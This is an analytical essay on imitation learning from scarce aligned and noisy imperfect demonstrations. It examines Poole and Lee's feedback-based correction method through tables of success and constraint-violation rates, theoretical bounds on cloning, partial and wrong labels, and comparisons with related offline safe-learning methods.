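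The two SlowHop agents also fail in different ways. The clone's misalignment rate has a standard deviation of 0.006 between episodes, so it behaves much like its demonstrator, which breaks the limit in 1 per cent of steps. The FMR agent's standard deviation is 0.168, which would fit an agent that speeds for half the episode in about 13 per cent of episodes and never speeds in the rest. The policy seems to have retained a fast gait from the imperfect recordings, and the robot sometimes uses it.

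Poole and Lee write that ReCOIL with FMR outperforms or matches both baselines on the high-overlap tasks. This is fair, but there are only two such tasks, and one is a tie. They also take the low-overlap results as confirmation that FMR works best when the imperfect recordings share behaviour with the aligned ones. This understates the problem, because on those tasks the method did worse than training without the imperfect recordings. The claim in their abstract that FMR is robust even with scarce aligned data and "uninformative noisy demonstrations" is harder to defend. PathBB at 10-50 has both, and the agent did better there without the imperfect recordings.

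Adding aligned recordings did not always make ReCOIL with FMR perform as well as cloning. On PathBB, it needed 25 aligned recordings and 50 labelled imperfect ones to do about as well (0.880 and 0.073) as cloning did with 10 aligned recordings alone. On SlowHop, even with all 50 aligned recordings, it had twice the clone's misalignment rate.

If the aligned recordings are already separated from the rest, it therefore makes sense to clone them first, because this takes very little extra work. This option requires some clean recordings. *Counterfactual Behavior Cloning* (2025) addresses the case where all the human demonstrations are noisy, and tries to extrapolate from them to the behaviour people intended.

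### How much of the damage the labels undo

Adding the unlabelled results for ReCOIL separates the effect of the imperfect recordings from the effect of the labels. These are misalignment rates:

| Task | Cloning, 10 aligned only | ReCOIL, 10-50, no labels | ReCOIL with FMR, 10-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PathM | 0.167 | 0.150 | 0.020 |
| PathBB | 0.068 | 0.237 | 0.097 |
| SlowSwim | 0.0004 | 0.018 | 0.0009 |
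| SlowHop | 0.014 | 0.157 | 0.066 |
| SlowWalk | 0.071 | 0.344 | 0.165 |

On every task except PathM, misalignment was higher with the imperfect recordings than without them. The labels removed most of this increase, from about two thirds on SlowHop and SlowWalk to nearly all on SlowSwim. FMR's large percentage reductions on these four tasks therefore mostly undo the increase that the imperfect recordings caused.

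Task success recovered less. On PathBB, success was 26 points lower with the imperfect recordings, and adding the labels recovered 12 of those points. On PathM, success was higher with the imperfect recordings even without labels, at 0.855 compared with 0.710 for cloning the aligned recordings.

The first and second columns differ in algorithm as well as data, so the difference between their results doesn't exactly measure the effect of the recordings. Training ReCOIL on the 10 aligned recordings alone would have helped separate the effects of algorithm and data, but Poole and Lee don't report such a run.

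### Overlap: which imperfect steps do harm

Li, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Analysis of Offline Imitation With Supplementary Dataset*, worked out when extra recordings help a clone. Let $J_E$ be the expected return of the aligned behaviour and $J_I$ that of the imperfect behaviour. Let $\eta$ be the share of aligned recordings among $N$ in total, $T$ the episode length and $|S|$ the number of states. Leaving out constant factors, the learned policy falls short of the aligned behaviour by at most

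$$\frac{|S|\,T^2}{\eta N}\quad\text{(aligned only)}\qquad\text{or}\qquad(1-\eta)(J_E-J_I)+\frac{|S|\,T^2\log N}{N}\quad\text{(everything)}.$$

Cloning everything shrinks the term that depends on the amount of data, but it adds a term that more data cannot remove. At 10-50, $\eta$ is 1/6, so if the aligned behaviour always reaches the goal and the imperfect behaviour never does, the added term is 5/6, however many recordings there are in that proportion. Li and colleagues also prove that some tasks have a loss of this order.

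In this theory, a wrong action does harm only in a state that the aligned behaviour visits, where it competes with the right action. If the imperfect recordings contain none of these states, cloning all the recordings has the same bound as cloning the aligned ones alone.

The worst case is recordings that pass through the same states as the aligned ones but take different actions there, so low overlap is not a problem in itself. PathBB seems to be such a case, because all runs start in the same area, and most imperfect runs then head diagonally for the centre while the aligned runs follow the right-hand wall. On PathM, many imperfect runs take the right action for most of the corridor and go wrong only near the goal.

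Li and colleagues tested the idea on four simulated robots with one expert trajectory each. In one experiment, the extra data included copies of expert runs with noise added to the actions, so the states were right but many actions were wrong. Cloning everything did worse than cloning the single expert trajectory. In the other experiment, the extra data came from the training history of an agent that soon reached expert level, and cloning everything did much better. The proofs treat every state as separate and the expert as deterministic, so their results are a guide for neural networks and human demonstrators but aren't guaranteed to hold.

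With reweighting methods such as DemoDICE, if the classifier treats every state and action separately, weighted cloning gives exactly the same policy as cloning the aligned recordings alone. A good step that appears only in the imperfect recordings gets a weight of zero, because nothing in the aligned set matches it. Reweighting can beat discarding the imperfect recordings only if the classifier generalises from similar steps. In Li and colleagues' experiments, a penalty that kept the classifier smooth was crucial to good performance.

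A person's judgement doesn't depend on how closely a step resembles the aligned set, so it can identify steps that a classifier would misjudge. But labelling an action as bad only rules out that action, and the agent still has to learn the right one from the recordings. If the aligned recordings pass through the same state, they show the right action. In other states, the agent depends on whatever the imperfect recordings show.

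### Coverage: finding the way back

FMR assumes that the learned policy gives some probability to every action in the policy the person wants, $\pi_h$:

$$\pi_h(a\mid s)>0\ \Rightarrow\ \pi(a\mid s)>0 .$$

A network that ends in a softmax always meets this condition, because it never outputs exactly zero. In practice, the size of the probability matters more than whether it is zero. Suppose the policy assigns probabilities of 0.90 to a bad action, 0.099 to a mediocre one and 0.001 to the right one. After one bad label with $\beta=10$, the target policy's probabilities are 0.47, 0.52 and 0.005. The right action is still very rare, although it is now five times as likely.

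Whether correction helps also depends on which states the recordings cover. The clone trained on 10 hazard-free recordings for PathM still spent 17 per cent of its steps in a hazard, probably because of distribution shift. The imperfect recordings contain many routes back to PathM's corridor, but few to PathBB's bottom wall.

*Using Non-Expert Data to Robustify Imitation Learning via Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Huang, Scalise et al., 2025) presents RISE, a method that uses imperfect data in this way. RISE gives every expert step a reward of 1 and every other step a reward of 0, then runs offline reinforcement learning. An action in the imperfect data gains value if it leads back to expert states, even though its own reward is 0.

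The plain version often failed on robot manipulation tasks. In a continuous space, two recordings almost never pass through exactly the same state, so the algorithm had difficulty joining parts of different recordings. Huang and colleagues found that the learned values were reasonable near the data, but that the policy's range of actions was too narrow to use them. They widened the range by making the policy behave similarly in similar states. The resulting policies succeeded from a considerably wider set of starting conditions.

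*How to Leverage Diverse Demonstrations in Offline Imitation Learning* (2024) uses a related rule to select data, judging an imperfect step by the state it leads to rather than by its resemblance to what the expert did. Under this rule, a move from the centre of the arena back to the right-hand wall would be useful for PathBB, even though no aligned run contains it. Counting such moves might predict the value of a set of imperfect recordings better than overlap does.

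Discarding every bad recording can also remove useful examples of what to avoid. In *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline*, Xue, Yuan and colleagues (2026) study data with few or no violations. Their example is a robot whose operators stop it whenever it is about to hit something. The last recorded state breaks no rule, but the robot would have hit something if the operators had not stopped it. A learner trained only on such data treats these states as safe.

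Their method, PROCO, fills the gap with simulated failures. A language model turns a written description of the constraint into a deliberately cautious cost function, and a learned model of the environment generates runs that violate the constraint. On safe-only data from Safety-Gymnasium, Xue and colleagues report safety improvements of over 400 per cent for existing algorithms. Those algorithms are also trained to maximise reward, which can push them away from the recorded behaviour. A clone is trained only to imitate that behaviour, so missing violations should harm it less, although it can still drift.

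### How many recordings need labels

Labelling takes time, so Poole and Lee tested how many of the 50 imperfect recordings need labels. They kept the labels on 10 or 25 chosen at random, or on all 50, and left the rest unlabelled. Every test also used 50 aligned recordings, with ReCOIL as the imitation algorithm. On the navigation tasks, labelling half the imperfect recordings was slightly worse than labelling all of them, and labelling a fifth was only marginally better than plain ReCOIL. SlowHop followed the same pattern, while results on SlowSwim and SlowWalk hardly changed.

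The cloning calculation used earlier for FMR's penalty suggests why the gains fade. If many recordings show the same bad action in a state but only some are labeled, the correction strength falls in proportion to the labeled share. The table gives the calculated, not experimental, probability that a clone still takes the bad action at the default strength of 2.30.

| Imperfect recordings judged | Effective strength | One good to one bad | One good to five bad |
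|---|---|---|---|
| All | 2.30 | 0.27 | 0.38 |
| Half | 1.15 | 0.37 | 0.60 |
| A fifth | 0.46 | 0.44 | 0.76 |
| None | 0 | 0.50 | 0.83 |

The last column is closer to the case where aligned data are scarce. In that column, labelling only half the recordings leaves the bad action in the majority. Poole and Lee ran their test only at 50-50, so their results probably make partial labelling look better than it would at 10-50, unless repeating the aligned recordings compensates for their scarcity.

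If this explanation is right, raising $\alpha$ would offset some of the missing labels. With a fifth of the recordings judged, an $\alpha$ of 5 would restore the average strength in states that many runs share. But in a state that only one run visits, a single mistaken label would count five times as much.

Correction could improve SlowSwim only slightly, since ReCOIL without labels already broke the limit in only 0.3 per cent of steps at this ratio. In SlowWalk, FMR cut misalignment from 0.166 to 0.040, and 10 labelled recordings seem to have been about enough. But SlowWalk also uses positive labels on every aligned step. If those were kept throughout the test, they may account for much of the benefit.

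Gong and colleagues found a similar levelling-off with PreSa. Across eight Bullet-Safety tasks, the average normalised cost fell from 2.01 with 100 labelled pairs of segments to 1.09 with 500, 0.84 with 2,000 and 0.81 with 10,000. Reward stayed between 0.41 and 0.43 throughout, so the additional labels improved safety but had little effect on task performance.

### Negative labels alone

An evaluator who only has to mark mistakes has less to do. Poole and Lee ran their test without positive labels at all three data ratios. Each cell gives success and then the misalignment rate for ReCOIL with FMR:

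| Task and ratio | Both kinds of label | Negative only |
|---|---|---|
| PathM, 50-50 | 0.988, 0.015 | 0.993, 0.008 |
| PathM, 25-50 | 0.974, 0.014 | 0.982, 0.009 |
| PathM, 10-50 | 0.947, 0.020 | 0.933, 0.007 |
| PathBB, 50-50 | 0.919, 0.048 | 0.938, 0.036 |
| PathBB, 25-50 | 0.880, 0.073 | 0.892, 0.055 |
| PathBB, 10-50 | 0.708, 0.097 | 0.746, 0.134 |

Without the positive labels, success was higher in five of the six rows, and misalignment was lower in five. Every difference is small enough to be noise, so the positive labels may not be harmful, but they don't appear to help enough to justify collecting them. Misalignment was higher without them only on PathBB at 10-50. Positive labels might matter more there, because the aligned recordings give the least guidance about what to do instead, but a single result with five seeds is weak evidence for this.

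The evaluator in this experiment could use both keys, and the researchers deleted one kind of label afterwards. A person told to mark only mistakes might set a different threshold for what counts as one. Removing positive labels can also strengthen negative ones, because nearby key presses add up and a "good" may have cancelled a "bad".

### Large action spaces

The comparison with discarding complicates Poole and Lee's view that the walker's 729 possible actions explain its weak results. Cloning reached a return of 0.944 with the same actions and only 10 recordings. The number of actions alone therefore does not prevent learning from so little data, and the weak results must come partly from combining a large action space with imperfect recordings.

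One likely reason is that each label applies to a single combination of joint settings. Each of the walker's actions has 12 neighbours that differ from it in one joint. A stride that is too fast will usually still be too fast with one joint changed, but the label doesn't directly affect those neighbours. The swimmer has two joints, so each action has only four neighbours. A natural remedy would be to spread part of each label to similar actions. Poole and Lee similarly propose, for future work, sharing labels between similar pairs of state and action.

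### Where to put the labels

They also suggest concentrating labels where a recording departs from the wanted behaviour. Li and colleagues' theory supports this, because a departure is a wrong action in a state that the aligned behaviour visits. Ten minutes of wandering after the departure may need no labels.

Poole and Lee did not test label placement separately. They cite SlowHop as support because its labels start where each violation begins, but SlowHop also differs from the other tasks in its robot and data, and discarding the imperfect recordings worked better there. Its labels may also come too late, because the robot makes the push that causes the excess speed before it exceeds the limit, and the rule leaves that push unmarked. The walker's rule avoids this problem for falls by covering the 15 steps before each one.

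A direct test would give two groups of recordings the same number of labels, placed at departures in one group and at random in the other. A program could suggest departures to label by finding where each imperfect run leaves the region the aligned runs occupy.

### Wrong labels

FMR's penalty is linear in the label, so if a random share $q$ of the labels on an action has the wrong sign, the average label and the correction strength are both multiplied by $1-2q$. Flipping 10, 20 or 30 per cent of the labels reduces the strength from its default of 2.30 to 1.84, 1.38 or 0.92. When the strength is below 1, a clone goes back to always taking the bad action in states where nobody recorded an alternative.

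Poole and Lee did not train with deliberately wrong labels. Gong and colleagues' figures for PreSa on four Bullet-Safety tasks show how its normalised cost changes as more labels are wrong:

| Safety labels flipped | BallRun | BallCircle | DroneRun | DroneCircle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.33 | 0.72 |
| 10 per cent | 0.37 | 0.07 | 0.37 | 0.92 |
| 20 per cent | 0.92 | 0.26 | 0.44 | 1.20 |
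| 30 per cent | 1.49 | 0.49 | 0.26 | 1.41 |

The average reward rose from 0.28 with correct safety labels to 0.34 with 30 per cent flipped. The wrong labels loosened the constraint without making the agents less skilled, so a designer who looked only at task performance would miss the problem. Flipping preferences had the opposite effect. With 30 per cent flipped, PreSa stayed within the limit on all four tasks, but its reward on DroneCircle fell from 0.54 to 0.18.

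PreSa's lead over other methods is less consistent than Gong and colleagues suggest. On BallRun with 30 per cent of safety labels flipped, a simpler baseline that gives each segment one combined label for safety and preference had a cost of 0.13, compared with PreSa's 1.49. But with no labels flipped, that baseline's cost was 4.79, so its results are too erratic to rely on.

Human mistakes are probably more harmful than random label flips. PreSa had 20,000 segment labels, so random errors largely average out. Someone who evaluated 50 runs may have made the same mistake in all of them, such as always pressing the key too late or misjudging where the corridor ends. These errors don't cancel, so the correction would consistently push the policy the wrong way in the affected states.

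Sorting mistakes have a similar effect on methods that don't use labels. In the experiments in *Imitating the Imperfect*, rewards were lower when the scoring model was worse at telling good demonstrations from bad. Discarding has the same weakness, because one misfiled recording makes up a tenth of an aligned set of 10.

Poole and Lee also did not test several evaluators, continuous actions, physical robots or fewer than 10 aligned recordings.

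### Errors that only interaction can fix

Labels on old recordings can correct the demonstrators' mistakes, but not mistakes that only the trained agent makes, because the evaluator never sees those. How much this matters depends on the learner and the demonstrations.

Spencer and colleagues distinguish three situations. If the learner can represent the expert's policy exactly, a large enough set of recordings is sufficient. If it can't, but the expert at least occasionally visits every state the learner will reach, recordings plus a simulator are sufficient. If the expert never visits some of those states, the learner has to ask the expert what to do there, and no offline method can avoid errors that grow with the square of the episode length.

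For the middle case, suppose the learner visits no state more than $C$ times as often as the expert does, and that one mistake costs at most $u$. The extra cost of cloning with error rate $\epsilon$ over $T$ steps is then at most

$$\min(T\,C\,u\,\epsilon,\ T^2\epsilon).$$

With $T=100$, $\epsilon=0.001$, $u=1$ and $C=5$, the bound is 0.5 instead of 10. Imperfect recordings that cover more states don't guarantee this improvement, because the bound assumes that the actions recorded in those states are the expert's.

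In *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?*, Viano, Moulin and colleagues (2026) study learners that can represent the value of the expert's actions but not the expert's policy. They prove that such a learner can succeed with an algorithm that queries the expert during training. An offline algorithm can't in general, unless its data grow with the number of states or the complexity of the possible expert policies. In their experiments, the interactive method's lead was largest when the learner's network was much smaller than the expert's. They note that when the learner can represent the expert's policy, the earlier result of Foster and colleagues applies and the apparent advantage of interaction disappears.

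This may explain the pattern in the aligned-only results. In the three locomotion tasks, the demonstrator and learner both used networks with two layers of 256 units, so the learner should be able to represent the demonstrator's policy. Policies cloned from 10 recordings came within 6 per cent of the demonstrator's return on each task. In the navigation tasks, the demonstrators were people, who may have acted on things the lidar doesn't detect, and policies cloned from 10 of their recordings missed the goal in 15 to 29 per cent of episodes.

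If a simulator is available, the evaluator could also judge the trained agent's own runs, and the designer could add the labeled runs to the data and train again. This would be easier for the evaluator than DAgger, which requires the correct action for every state the agent reaches. But the agent still could not learn what to do instead from a label of "bad", so someone would have to demonstrate a recovery wherever the recordings contain none.
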